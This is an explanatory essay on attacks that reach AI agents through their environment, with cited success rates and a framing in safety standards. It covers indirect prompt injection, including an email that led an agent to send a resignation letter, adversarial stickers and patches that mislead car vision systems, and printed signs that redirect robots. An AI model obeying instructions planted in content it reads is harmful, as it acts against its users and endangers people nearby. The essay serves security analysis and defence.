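# Attacks on AI agents through their environment, and how hazard analysis should treat them

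## Attacking an agent through what it perceives

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, such as a driverless car or a browser assistant that reads and answers a person's email. An environmental attack changes what an agent perceives so that its unaltered software does what the attacker wants. The attacker does not need a password or access to the machine the agent runs on.

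For example, someone puts stickers on a stop sign. A person can still read "stop", but a self-driving car's vision model classifies the sign as a speed limit, so the car drives through the junction without stopping. The camera and brakes work, and the car is running the code its manufacturer installed.

An email can similarly mislead an agent that reads text. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an internal test of Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can click, type and send messages for the user. OpenAI had trained a language model to search for weaknesses in the agent, and this model placed an email in the user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, it treated the email as authoritative and sent the resignation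 letter instead. OpenAI then used the finding to strengthen Atlas. It gave no success rate for this attack, so the test shows that the attack can work but not how often it would.

### Where the attack enters

Both agents work in a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. ISO 21448, the international safety standard for automated driving functions, calls this the "Sense-Plan-Act model" (ISO, 2022). In a car, cameras and other sensors supply a picture of the road, planning software chooses a manoeuvre, and the steering and brakes carry it out. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines agents built on language models similarly: the agent perceives inputs from its environment, keeps track of its state from one turn to the next, plans, and changes the environment through tools or messages to other agents. An email assistant senses by loading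 messages into the model's input, decides by having the model generate the next step, and acts by using a tool to send the reply. Each action changes the environment, and the loop starts again.

An environmental attack changes what the agent senses, and the agent then runs as designed on an input the attacker has chosen. In a direct compromise, the attacker instead gains access to the agent's code, model, credentials or control channels and changes or commands them, for example with a stolen administrator's login. The survey *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (Deng, Gui and Zhang, 2026) similarly lists "environment injection", which works through web pages, emails, documents and screen elements, separately from "model tampering", which covers hidden triggers in the model.

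Memory complicates the distinction between environmental attacks and direct compromises. Many agents save notes and retrieve them in later sessions, so a sentence that an agent reads today can affect what it does next month. The attack is still environmental if the agent copied the sentence into memory during its normal work, whereas an intruder who wrote it into the memory database has compromised the agent directly. The agent may do exactly the same thing in both cases.

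### A pattern, an instruction or a false fact

An attacker can plant a pattern that corrupts the agent's perception, an instruction that the agent follows, or a false fact that it treats as true. The distinction matters mainly because a defence against one may do nothing against the others.

Carefully chosen changes to an image can make a vision model mislabel it, even when a person notices little or nothing. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. An adversarial patch is a printed or projected pattern that an attacker places in a scene for the same purpose. If a self-driving car passes a stop sign because of stickers on it, the cause is a wrong label for the sign, not an order to the car or an error in its traffic rules.

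A planted instruction can work even when the agent perceives it accurately. The Atlas agent read the email correctly but treated a stranger's text as an order. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Someone places instructions in content that an agent reads, such as a web page or email, and the agent follows them. It is called indirect because the attacker never communicates with the agent directly, whereas in direct prompt injection the user types the hostile text.

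An attacker can mislead an agent by planting a false statement, even if the agent reads accurately and follows only its user's orders. The agent reaches the attacker's conclusion because it takes the statement as true. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) describes a test in which one, three or five of the ten passages that an agent retrieved were false. The false passages were either formal with many citations, neutral like a news agency report, or hedged like a rumour. An agent that recognised its uncertainty and declined to answer did not count as misled. The researchers also planted fake sources whose links led in circles or to dead ends, and recorded whether agents entered the trap.

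False information can also have physical effects. *AI Agent Traps*, a Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, cites earlier demonstrations in which attackers sent navigation apps traffic data from drivers who did not exist. The apps then directed real drivers towards a single chokepoint, though each route was reasonable given the reported traffic.

An attack can combine these kinds. Franklin and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment in which Bagdasaryan and colleagues slightly altered images and sound recordings so that a model would find an instruction in them. A filter that looks for commands in text would miss that instruction, and it would also miss a false statistic, which contains no command.

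### Why language models mix up data and instructions

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first account of indirect prompt injection. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an application that fetches web pages or opens emails lets third parties put text in front of its language model. Researchers had previously assumed that the attacker was the user. An attacker can place the text on a public page or in a code repository for the application to retrieve, or send it by email. A user can also deliver it unknowingly, by copying text from the attacker's site and pasting it into a chat.

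Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, on code-completion tools, and on their own test applications. When Bing Chat could read the page open in the user's browser, instructions on that page affected its behaviour even if the user could not see them. These were worked examples on systems that are now more than three years old, so they don't show how often current agents fail. The analysis has held up better than the evidence. The researchers compared processing untrusted text to running untrusted code, and they worked out what might follow: theft of personal data, fraud, distorted summaries, and emails that make one assistant pass the attack on to the next. They described the result as a full compromise of the model while it is running, but the attack is still environmental because nobody has altered the model.

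SQL injection, an older attack on databases, helps explain a limit of the comparison with code. A website that looks up a customer sends its database a command, written in the language SQL, with the customer's name inside it. In the attack, a visitor types SQL where the name should go, and the database executes it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the name separately, so that the database never treats the name as something to execute.

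A language model has no separate channel of that kind. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of a fetched page all reach it as one sequence of tokens (word fragments), and it predicts a likely next token from the whole sequence. Developers can label fetched text as untrusted and train the model to ignore commands inside it. But the label is only more tokens in the same sequence, and the training only makes the model less likely to follow those commands.

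For this reason, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in December 2025 against treating prompt injection and SQL injection as the same problem. According to the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection Can't Be Fully Mitigated, NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead* (2025) quotes the agency's view that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy like the one for SQL injection. OpenAI also considers a full solution unlikely and compares prompt injection to online scams, but it expects continued retraining and surrounding safeguards to reduce the risk materially. The two positions are compatible because a developer can make attacks rare and difficult and still be unable to guarantee that the next one will fail.

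### Six classes of trap

Franklin and colleagues offered a broader classification in March 2026. They define an "agent trap" as content in a web page or other digital resource engineered to misdirect or exploit a visiting agent. The attacker alters the environment rather than the model. The classification groups traps by the part of the agent's operation they target.

| Class of trap | Target | What the attacker plants |
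|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | Instructions in parts of a page or media file that software processes and people do not see |
| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Slanted or authoritative wording that biases a conclusion, often without any command |
| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | False statements in a document store, or entries in the agent's long-term memory that do harm later |
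| Behavioural control | Action | Explicit commands, for example to send private data to the attacker |
| Systemic | Many agents at once | A signal, such as a fabricated financial report, to which similar agents all react |
| Human-in-the-loop | The human supervisor | Content that leads the agent to tire or mislead the person who approves its work |

The classes overlap, as Franklin and colleagues acknowledge. A sentence that makes an agent forward private files is behavioural control, and if human readers can't see the sentence, it is also content injection. The scheme is most useful as a checklist for a designer, who can go through the agent part by part and ask what hostile content could do there. It is less useful for counting attacks, because one email may fall into several classes.

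The evidence for the classes is uneven. For content injection, Franklin and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Verma and Yadav put adversarial instructions into the code of 280 web pages. The instructions changed 15 to 29 per cent of the models' summaries, depending on the model. On WASP, a benchmark for web agents, agents at least partly followed simple injected instructions in up to 86 per cent of scenarios but completed the attacker's goal far less often.

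That gap affects how to read any attack success rate, which is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts under stated test conditions. A researcher who counts the agent's first wrong step as a success will report a much higher rate than one who counts only attacks that cause the harm. The rate also depends on the task and the agent, so a figure from one study is not a general rate for agents. For attempts to extract private data, Franklin and colleagues report average success rates of around 20 per cent in one set of banking-style tasks and above 80 per cent in another study, which tested five agents with access to the browser and operating system.

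There is much less evidence for the last two classes. Franklin and colleagues describe systemic and human-in-the-loop traps as more theoretical, and expect them to emerge as more agents come into use. Their main illustration of a cascade is the "flash crash" of 2010, when a large automated sell order set off a spiral among trading algorithms, but that did not involve content planted for a language model to read. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"* reports that Matija Franklin made a stronger claim on social media, writing that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks. The paper's wording is safer to rely on, because a laboratory demonstration of one mechanism does not establish that the whole class threatens agents in use.

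### A known weakness and a deliberate trigger

Safety engineers already have terms for a system that causes harm although nothing in it has broken. ISO 21448 calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency. It can be a gap in the specification, such as the omission of an uncommon road sign, which the system then cannot handle properly, or a limit of performance, such as a sensor's restricted range. Either kind contributes to hazardous behaviour only when a triggering condition activates it. A triggering condition is a specific condition of a scenario that initiates the system's reaction.

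In ISO's example, a car's automatic emergency braking system mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The functional insufficiency is the system's limited ability to tell the two apart. The triggering condition is the circumstance on the highway that leads to the mistake. The unnecessary braking is the hazardous behaviour, and it creates a hazard, a potential source of harm. Whether anyone is harmed depends on the rest of the scene, such as whether another car is following too closely to stop. The safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, is the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that arise from such insufficiencies.

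Nobody in ISO's example intends any harm. But if someone learned which signs make the car brake and put one up beside the road, the insufficiency, the braking and the danger to the driver behind would all be the same. ISO 21448 covers only road vehicles, but its terms also fit the Atlas test. The functional insufficiency is the model's inability to reliably separate data from instructions, the triggering condition is the planted email, and the hazardous behaviour is sending the resignation letter. ISO notes that an insufficiency may be known or unknown at a given point in a system's life. The insufficiency behind prompt injection is known, and the makers discuss it in public.

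ISO defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and an attacker's intention makes the probability harder to estimate. Engineers can use road data to estimate how often a car will meet a confusing sign by accident, but they have no comparable data on a person who chooses the sign, the place and the moment, and who may try something else once the maker has fixed the first weakness. That is a reason to give the problem to security specialists, and ISO excludes cybersecurity threats from the scope of ISO 21448. But those specialists may find no intrusion or altered software, only a limitation that the safety engineers had already documented.

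Franklin and colleagues want policymakers to distinguish content that an agent misunderstands because of its own limitations from traps that someone has set for it, but a stickered stop sign fits both descriptions. They also note that if a hijacked agent commits a financial crime, the law has not yet settled how to divide liability between the agent's operator, the model's provider and the website's owner. Makers face the same difficulty earlier, when they decide which team must analyse the danger and who may accept the remaining risk. They have to decide whether a known weakness that an attacker deliberately triggers is a safety hazard, a security threat or both.

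## Stickers on traffic signs and roads

Since 2017, researchers have put stickers, tape and printed patterns on road signs and road surfaces to see whether the vision systems in cars misread them. The first tests used models the researchers built themselves, and the attacks usually worked. When researchers later tried published attacks on production cars, most failed, though a few worked reliably. The results also depend on what counts as a success, because a car may still stop at the line even if its model mislabels the sign in many video frames.

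### Why a small pattern can change a label

An image classifier is a model that assigns a label to a picture. It receives the picture as numbers for the brightness and colour of each pixel, computes a score for every label it can assign, and picks the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the model until it labels its example pictures correctly, but the model may come to rely on details that a person would ignore.

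Many small changes to a picture can add up to a different label. Suppose a grey picture has 10,000 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and the label "stop" leads "speed limit" by 4 points. Turning any one pixel from black to white would shift that lead by 0.05 points. An attacker makes each pixel lighter or darker by 0.01, which is too little to notice, choosing whichever direction reduces the lead. The lead falls by 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.01, or 5 points, so the label changes. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the lead by about 0.05 points. A sticker covers far fewer pixels, but it can change each of them much more.

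Real networks are more complicated than this sum, but they show the same effect. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) reproduces a well-known example from Goodfellow and colleagues, in which a network labelled a photograph as a panda with 57.7 per cent confidence. After the researchers added faint, carefully computed noise, the network labelled it a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence, although the picture looked the same to a person.

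An attacker who edits a digital image controls every pixel value the model receives, but a printed pattern has to reach the model through a camera. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) lists the difficulties this creates. The distance and angle change continuously as a car approaches, so a pattern that works from one position may fail from the next. Light, weather and dirt also alter the image. The attacker can change the sign but not its background. A camera may not register very faint changes, and printers do not reproduce colours exactly.

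### Stop signs and the first dispute

Eykholt and colleagues wanted a pattern that would still work under these conditions, so they computed it from many pictures of signs, taken or simulated at different distances, angles and light levels. They made the stickers look like ordinary graffiti. The pattern contained no written instructions, unlike the signs that other researchers have used to redirect robots.

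The researchers built two road-sign classifiers, which labelled 91 and 95.7 per cent of their ordinary test images correctly. With black and white stickers on a real stop sign, the first classifier gave the wrong label the researchers had chosen in all the laboratory images and in 84.8 per cent of the video frames from a car driving towards the sign. Against the second classifier, stickers succeeded in 80 per cent of the stationary conditions and 87.5 per cent of the video frames. The researchers had full access to both models. The car in the road test only carried the camera, and the labels did not affect its braking or acceleration.

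Other researchers were already disputing whether physical attacks worked. According to the history in *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), Kurakin and colleagues gave the first physical demonstration in 2016. Lu and colleagues replied in 2017 that such attacks were hard to achieve under realistic changes of view, and soon afterwards two groups, including Eykholt's, produced attacks that survived those changes. Lu and colleagues then published *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), and the detectors in their tests still recognised the stickered signs. A detector has to find the sign in the whole scene, as a car's software must, whereas a classifier labels a picture already cropped to the sign.

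The word "currently" in that title was warranted, because Eykholt's group extended its method to a detector called YOLO. A team at the University of California, Irvine later rebuilt that attack from the published description and measured a success rate of 61.0 per cent, close to the original figure of about 63.5 per cent. The basic finding, that stickers can mislead a vision model outdoors, has therefore been independently replicated.

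Press coverage sometimes overstated the 2017 experiment. A 2020 news story, archived by News Sniffer as *Hackers trick Tesla into breaking speed limit by 50mph*, credits Dawn Song, one of Eykholt's co-authors, with tricking a Tesla into reading a stop sign as a 45 mph limit. The experiment produced that misreading in the team's own classifier, not a Tesla's.

### Tests on production cars

Keen Security Lab, a research team at the Chinese company Tencent, tested a Tesla. The researchers had earlier broken into the car's driver-assistance computer, which let them study its vision software closely, but the lane tests only required changing the road.

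The team first tried to hide a lane marking from the car. Patches around the line removed it from the car's display, but a driver would probably notice even the smallest version that worked. They concluded that the lane recognition was robust against this attack, and suspected that Tesla had trained it on many broken and partly hidden lines.

Tencent Keen Security Lab then tried the reverse, placing a few small stickers on the ground at an intersection to suggest a lane that did not exist. The self-steering car followed them as a continuation of its lane and crossed into the oncoming lane. The lab gave no success rate, so the test shows only that the manoeuvre was possible in that setting. It traced the failure to the car's reliance on camera-based lane recognition alone. A car that also had data on the direction of traffic in each lane could have rejected the false marking.

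Tesla replied that this was "not a real-world concern", because a driver can override the system at any time with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be ready to do so. In effect, Tesla made the driver responsible for handling the hazard. Experts quoted in FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road* said the demonstration raised safety concerns but fell outside the accepted scope of attacks against autonomous vehicles.

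Later in 2019, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign classifier. Its altered speed-limit signs consistently misled a car's perception system in real driving conditions, even though the researchers had no access to the system's internal model.

The best-known case followed in February 2020 with *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the result of 18 months of work at the security company McAfee. Its researchers began with stickers that misled their own webcam classifier, then tried them on two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, with a camera system from the supplier Mobileye. The cars read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. The researchers removed stickers one by one to see when the effect would stop, and a single strip of black tape about two inches long still caused the misreading.

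The misreading also affected the car's speed, because these Teslas could set the cruise control to the speed limit the camera had read. In the test, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph until the testers braked. This seemed to happen only when the driver switched on cruise control in a particular way, and only the first time.

McAfee told Tesla and Mobileye about the problem in the autumn of 2019. Neither company said it planned to fix the existing platform, though Mobileye said that newer versions dealt with the problem. The attack did not work on a 2020 car with the latest Mobileye camera, but McAfee described its testing of that car as very limited. Claims Journal (2020) reports Mobileye's reply that the alteration could also fool human drivers. A person could misread the digits, but on an ordinary street they would have other reasons to doubt an 85 mph limit.

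Both products have changed since these tests. By 2020 new Teslas no longer used Mobileye's technology and, according to McAfee, did not appear to read traffic signs at all. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, describe Tesla's later driving systems as camera-only by design, without radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light). Mobileye said in 2020 that autonomous vehicles would check what their cameras read against other data, such as maps compiled from many cars. The results that Keen Lab published in 2019 and McAfee in 2020 therefore no longer apply to new cars, but they still matter for old ones, because a car can stay on the road for many years after its maker has switched to another camera.

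An attacker can also use a projector to place a false sign in front of a car. *Spoofing Mobileye 630’s Video Camera* describes such an attack on an off-the-shelf Mobileye unit and shows that a drone could carry it out, so the attacker would not have to be there.

### From a wrong label to a dangerous manoeuvre

In most of these tests a model or a camera system made an error, but a car did something dangerous in only a few. It helps to separate three levels of success.

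| Level | What goes wrong | What researchers count |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The model mislabels or misses a sign in an image | Wrong images or video frames |
| Perception system | The car's software settles on the wrong sign, or none, after combining many frames and any other data | Approaches to the sign that end with a wrong reading |
| Vehicle | The car runs a stop sign, leaves its lane or hits something | Test runs that end in a violation or crash |

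Wang, Luo and colleagues, the Irvine team that had rebuilt the YOLO attack, measured the gap between the first level and the third in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023). They tested five pairings of a published attack with an object detector, printing the altered stop signs at full size and filming them from the roadside at distances from 45 to 4 metres. They then put the measured detection rates into a driving simulator with a complete set of software for tracking, planning and control. The simulated car approached the sign ten times at each of three speeds: 25, 30 and 35 mph.

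The attacks succeeded on about 45 per cent of single frames on average, and the best attack succeeded on 71 per cent, but the car never crossed the stop line.

The outcome depended on how far the car was from the sign when the attacks worked. A car's tracking software follows an object from frame to frame and keeps it for a while after the detector loses it. The tracker in Baidu's Apollo, a widely used system, accepts an object after detecting it in four consecutive frames and drops it only after six frames without a detection. A car at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to brake. One of the attacks succeeded in 53 per cent of frames overall, but at 15 to 20 metres the detector found the sign in 90 per cent of them. The software was therefore tracking the sign when the car had to brake, and errors at other distances made no difference.

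Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for the whole vehicle, and the violation rate rose from zero to around 70 per cent on average. The rate ranged from 10 per cent for one detector at 25 mph to 100 per cent for the same detector at 35 mph.

The original result of zero violations also depended on the settings. When the team tried other braking and tracking settings at 35 mph, one unmodified attack caused violations in 20 per cent of runs with Apollo's tracker and gentle braking, and in 50 per cent with another tracker. With hard braking it caused none. The simulation may also have understated the risk, because it dropped detections at random, at the measured rate. Consecutive frames of a real approach look much alike, so real misses probably come in runs, and a tracker is more likely to lose an object during a long run of misses than during the same number of scattered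 ones.

The result for stop signs does not hold for every object. In the same simulator, an existing T-shirt pattern that makes detectors miss the wearer led to collisions in about 47 per cent of runs. A redesigned version raised that to 82 per cent.

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work by Sato and colleagues in which patches on the road made automated lane-centring systems leave the lane before a driver could react. This weakens Tesla's reply to the stickers at the intersection, because a driver can override a manoeuvre only if there is enough time to react.

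Few researchers have measured success at the third level. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, searched the literature from 2017 to 2024 for attacks that manipulate a vehicle's surroundings or inputs and cause the vehicle itself to fail. The search returned 9,748 papers, of which 21 met their criteria. Most of these used simulators, and only four attacks worked without inside knowledge of the vision model. The team also found little research on why some model errors spread through a vehicle's software while others do not.

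### The 2025 test of commercial systems

The largest test at the second level is *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. It considered five production models and tested the sign-recognition systems of four. The attacks came from earlier academic papers and were either hiding attacks, which make the system miss a real sign, or appearing attacks, which make it report a sign that is not there.

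Two of 30 combinations of an attack and a commercial system worked, and both worked reliably. The success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers.

The researchers attribute much of the difference to memory. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory after recognising it, even if the camera then lost sight of it. This is useful in ordinary traffic, where a lorry may briefly block the view. It also means that a hiding attack must work for the car's whole approach, because one clear view is enough for the car to store the sign. Memory helps an appearing attack, since the car may also store a false sign after a brief mistake.

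Suppose a car looks at a sign 20 times, and a hiding attack has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding on each look. If the looks are independent, the chance that it succeeds on all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. An appearing attack with only a 10 per cent chance on each look has an 88 per cent chance of working at least once. These figures are not predictions for any car, because real looks are not independent and real systems may need several frames to accept a sign. But they show why the share of misread frames, the usual measure in academic papers, can overstate the threat from hiding attacks and understate the threat from appearing attacks. The researchers therefore proposed new measures that take memory into account, and some earlier claims were no longer supported when the results were recalculated.

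The researchers ran each combination only three times. An attack that works half the time would still fail all three runs one time in eight, so the failure of any single combination is weak evidence. The 28 failures together are much better evidence that published attacks rarely carry over. The cars also drove at only 5 mph, which probably made hiding attacks less likely to succeed, because a slow approach gives the camera more chances of a clear view.

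The failures also don't show that the four systems would resist an attack made for them. Most of the patterns came from work on academic models, and the researchers were testing whether those patterns would transfer to the four systems. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* had already shown that people without access to a commercial system could produce signs that misled it.

### Tests since then

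*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) appears to be the newest published test on production cars. It describes patterns that look to people like advertising logos or street art but that sign-recognition systems read as a particular traffic sign. The patterns also worked on the commercial systems of two leading car brands. This is an appearing attack, the kind that a car's memory does least to prevent. It also avoids some of the risk of tampering with an official sign, because the pattern could be on a T-shirt or the back of a vehicle.

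Most academic tests published in 2026 still used research models, and some were small. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), researchers applied Eykholt's method to a real 35 mph sign and photographed it from four distances. Four ordinary models labelled the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and versions trained with the researchers' defence did so in 12 of 16. The patterns were not made for the defended models, so an attacker who knew the defence might do better. The researchers leave that test to future work.

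The farthest of those photographs was taken from less than five metres away. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) printed its altered signs on A4 paper, much smaller than real signs, and showed examples from half a metre away. *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection* (D'Urso, 2026) also used a detector for a research vehicle. Results at such short range have little bearing on stop signs, because a car at 30 mph has to start braking about 15 metres away. They are more relevant to speed limits, which a car can apply as it passes the sign, but by then the car has usually seen the sign from farther away.

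The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that repeated black and white stripes can disturb the software that estimates how far away an obstacle is. This error could make a car or robot swerve or collide even if it has identified the obstacle correctly.

Wang and colleagues found that separate tracking and planning steps protected the simulated car from errors in single frames. Some newer driving systems are "end-to-end", meaning that a single model turns camera images directly into a planned path. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues argue that this design, together with reliance on cameras alone, makes it easier for perception errors to affect steering and braking.

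*Off the Rails* (2026) tested four planners of this kind on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. In one scene, a patch designed to cause collisions succeeded against all four planners, while a patch with a random texture left their collision rates unchanged. Across all the scenes, however, the patch barely affected one planner, whose collision rate stayed below 4 per cent. The researchers warn against calling that planner robust, because direct changes to its digital input badly degraded its performance.

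### How realistic are these attacks?

There seems to be no confirmed case of anyone using an adversarial patch to crash a car on a public road. Tesla said in 2019 that it had never seen a customer affected by any of the research in Keen Lab's report. McAfee called its own work "highly academic". Steve Povolny, who led the McAfee research group, told Fortune (2020) that it was "quite improbable that we'll ever see this in the wild" before truly autonomous vehicles arrive.

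The sceptics also argue that there are easier ways to cause the same harm. A person who wants cars to run a stop sign can remove or cover it, and someone who wants a crash can put an obstacle in the road. Neither requires any knowledge of machine learning, and both endanger human drivers as well as automated ones. Most of the published attacks require inside knowledge of the model, so the attacker has to obtain that knowledge or build a close enough imitation of the model. Even then, the car's memory, its map or an attentive driver may stop the attack from working.

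These points justify a low estimate of how often such attacks happen today, but they are less convincing as a forecast. Povolny's remark came with a condition, and driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities with no one at the wheel to override a mistake. The lack of confirmed cases is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a crash investigator who finds tape on a scuffed sign has little reason to suspect an attack. Many people who saw McAfee's altered sign did not realise that anyone had changed it.

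Local drivers will notice a missing stop sign and may report it, but a sticker that affects only machines can stay in place much longer. It also affects every passing car with the same weakness, whereas human drivers do not all make the same mistake at the same sign. McAfee put the number of vehicles with Mobileye cameras at over 40 million, though it showed the fault only in an older version.

The commercial test supports part of each position. Attacks seldom carried over from academic models to the cars, so a single sticker is unlikely to mislead every make of car. But an attacker does not choose at random among 30 combinations. If one of them works reliably against a popular car, the low average should not reassure its maker or passengers. Before anyone can rate the risk sensibly, the maker needs to know the worst result for its own system, measured at ordinary driving speeds and at the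 level of the vehicle.

When many cars share a weakness, one software update may correct it in every car able to receive the update. But the makers of the 2016 Teslas knew about the fault months before the public did and had announced no plan to correct it in the cars already sold.

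## Written signs that redirect robots

Some newer robots can read any text their cameras pick up, so an attacker may be able to redirect one with an ordinary printed sentence. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CHAI*, short for "command hijacking against embodied AI", meaning AI that controls a physical machine. They placed misleading signs in view of simulated drones, driving software and a small robotic car. Depending on the task and the model, the system chose what the attacker wanted in 42 to 93 per cent of cases.

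### Why a robot reads signs

All the systems in these tests used vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. Engineers want these models mainly for rare situations. A driving system learns from recorded examples, which can't cover everything that may happen on a road. A vision-language model has also learned from a wide range of other images and text, so it may respond sensibly to something missing from the driving data.

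Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses a vision-language model to interpret scenes such as a vehicle on fire in the road ahead, an example from its *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025). A separate component combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. Waymo (2026) still describes this division between a fast component and a slower one.

A vision-language model can interpret a sentence on a poster and take it into account, whereas a conventional sign classifier can only choose from a fixed list of labels. In the systems that Burbano and colleagues tested, the model receives camera images and a question, such as which roof is safest to land on, and its answer becomes the robot's decision. The model processes the words on a sign together with the operator's question. Using a sign to redirect the robot is therefore indirect prompt injection, with the sign in place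 of a web page or email.

### The four tests

The attacker in these tests knows the robot's task, can put a sign where the robot will see it, and can query the model but not see its internal workings. The researchers used an automated search to find signs that worked across many views of a scene. They tested two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller InternVL2.5 8B, which anyone can download. Newer models now outperform both.

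In the first test, a drone making an emergency landing must choose between an empty roof and a crowded one with the attacker's sign on it. The images came from a simulator. The second test used DriveLM, a research system that answers a series of questions about six camera views before it chooses a driving action. The researchers digitally added signs to real street photographs. In a typical scene, the car is waiting for pedestrians to cross, and the attacker wants it to move.

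The third test used CloudTrack, which searches a drone's camera images for an object described in words. In the test scenario, the drone is looking for a police car, and the attacker puts a false marking on an ordinary car. In the fourth test, the researchers printed their signs and placed them in front of a small robotic car in a university building. Another robot blocked the car's path, so the correct decision was to stop.

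The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model chose what the attacker wanted, with and without the sign. The first three tests are on images that the researchers had not used to develop the signs.

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing (simulated images) | 0 | 71.4 | 21.9 | 52.2 |
| Driving (edited photographs) | 2.1 | 81.9 | 33.1 | 51.3 |
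| Aerial tracking (simulated images) | 0 | 91.0 | 15.0 | 66.5 |
| Robotic car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3 | 87.8 | 17.4 | 54.3 |
| Robotic car, sign beside the obstacle | 4.3 | 92.5 | 17.4 | 42.1 |

The columns without a sign provide a baseline, because a model can make the same mistake when no sign is present. InternVL chose the attacker's driving action in a third of the unaltered scenes, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points, and the reported ranges for the two rates overlap. The effect on GPT-4o is much clearer. However, the first three tests used little more than a hundred images in all.

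Burbano and colleagues also compared their CHAI signs with SceneTAP, an earlier method that composes a separate misleading text for each image. On the images used to develop the signs, SceneTAP misled GPT-4o in 6 per cent of landing cases, 56 per cent of driving cases and 77 per cent of tracking cases, compared with 73, 82 and 92 per cent for the CHAI signs. The paper's introduction and the university's announcement, UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026), give 95.5 per cent for tracking, but the highest rate in the paper's results is 92.5 per cent.

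### From a wrong answer to a wrong movement

Most of these figures count a model's answers, and research on stop signs has shown that a car's system can make many errors on single images without the car doing anything dangerous. The researchers therefore also ran complete simulated landings. The drone always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but with a sign it went to a roof strewn with debris in 92 per cent of runs, even as its height, viewing angle and lighting kept changing. The attack thus changed the vehicle's behaviour, though only in a simulator and with a single pair of roofs.

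The physical evidence comes from tests with a robotic car, in which the signs had to work despite imperfect printing, poor light and changes of position. Even in these tests, the published rates come from photographs taken by the car's camera and are based on the model's commands, not on collisions. UC Santa Cruz reports that printed signs also overrode the navigation of the car itself, but gives no separate rate for this.

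In each test the vision-language model made the final decision. A vehicle with lidar and a separate system for fast reactions might avoid an obstacle whatever the model recommended. The results show that the model is a weak point, but not how often a complete commercial vehicle would fail.

### Words instead of patterns

A CHAI sign makes sense to anyone who can read, unlike an adversarial patch, and it works mainly through its meaning. In Burbano and colleagues' tracking attack on GPT-4o, well-chosen words in plain black and white succeeded in 87 per cent of cases, while badly chosen words never succeeded, even in carefully chosen colours. The driving system also followed signs in Chinese and Spanish.

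The signs' appearance still affected how often they worked. In the landing test, better colours raised the success rate against GPT-4o from 25.5 to 72.75 per cent, and the researchers do not fully understand why. A conventional patch on the same task succeeded in 10 per cent of cases when it covered 5.5 per cent of the image, and in 40 per cent when it covered 64 per cent. The patch test used a third model, LLaVA, so its results do not measure how much signs outperform patches.

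Despite the name "command hijacking", some of the signs gave no command. The driving signs carried instructions, but the sign in the simulated landings falsely described a roof as safe, and the one in the tracking test misidentified a car. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on household robots, treats misleading text in a scene as a false label rather than an order. It cites a benchmark of 99 vision-language models in which such text lowered accuracy by 26 per cent on average.

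GPT-4o's written explanations suggest that it often perceived the scene correctly. In the robotic car test, it identified the obstacle and the risk of a collision but still directed the car forward because the sign implied that this was safe, so better perception would not have prevented the mistake.

### Independent tests in 2026

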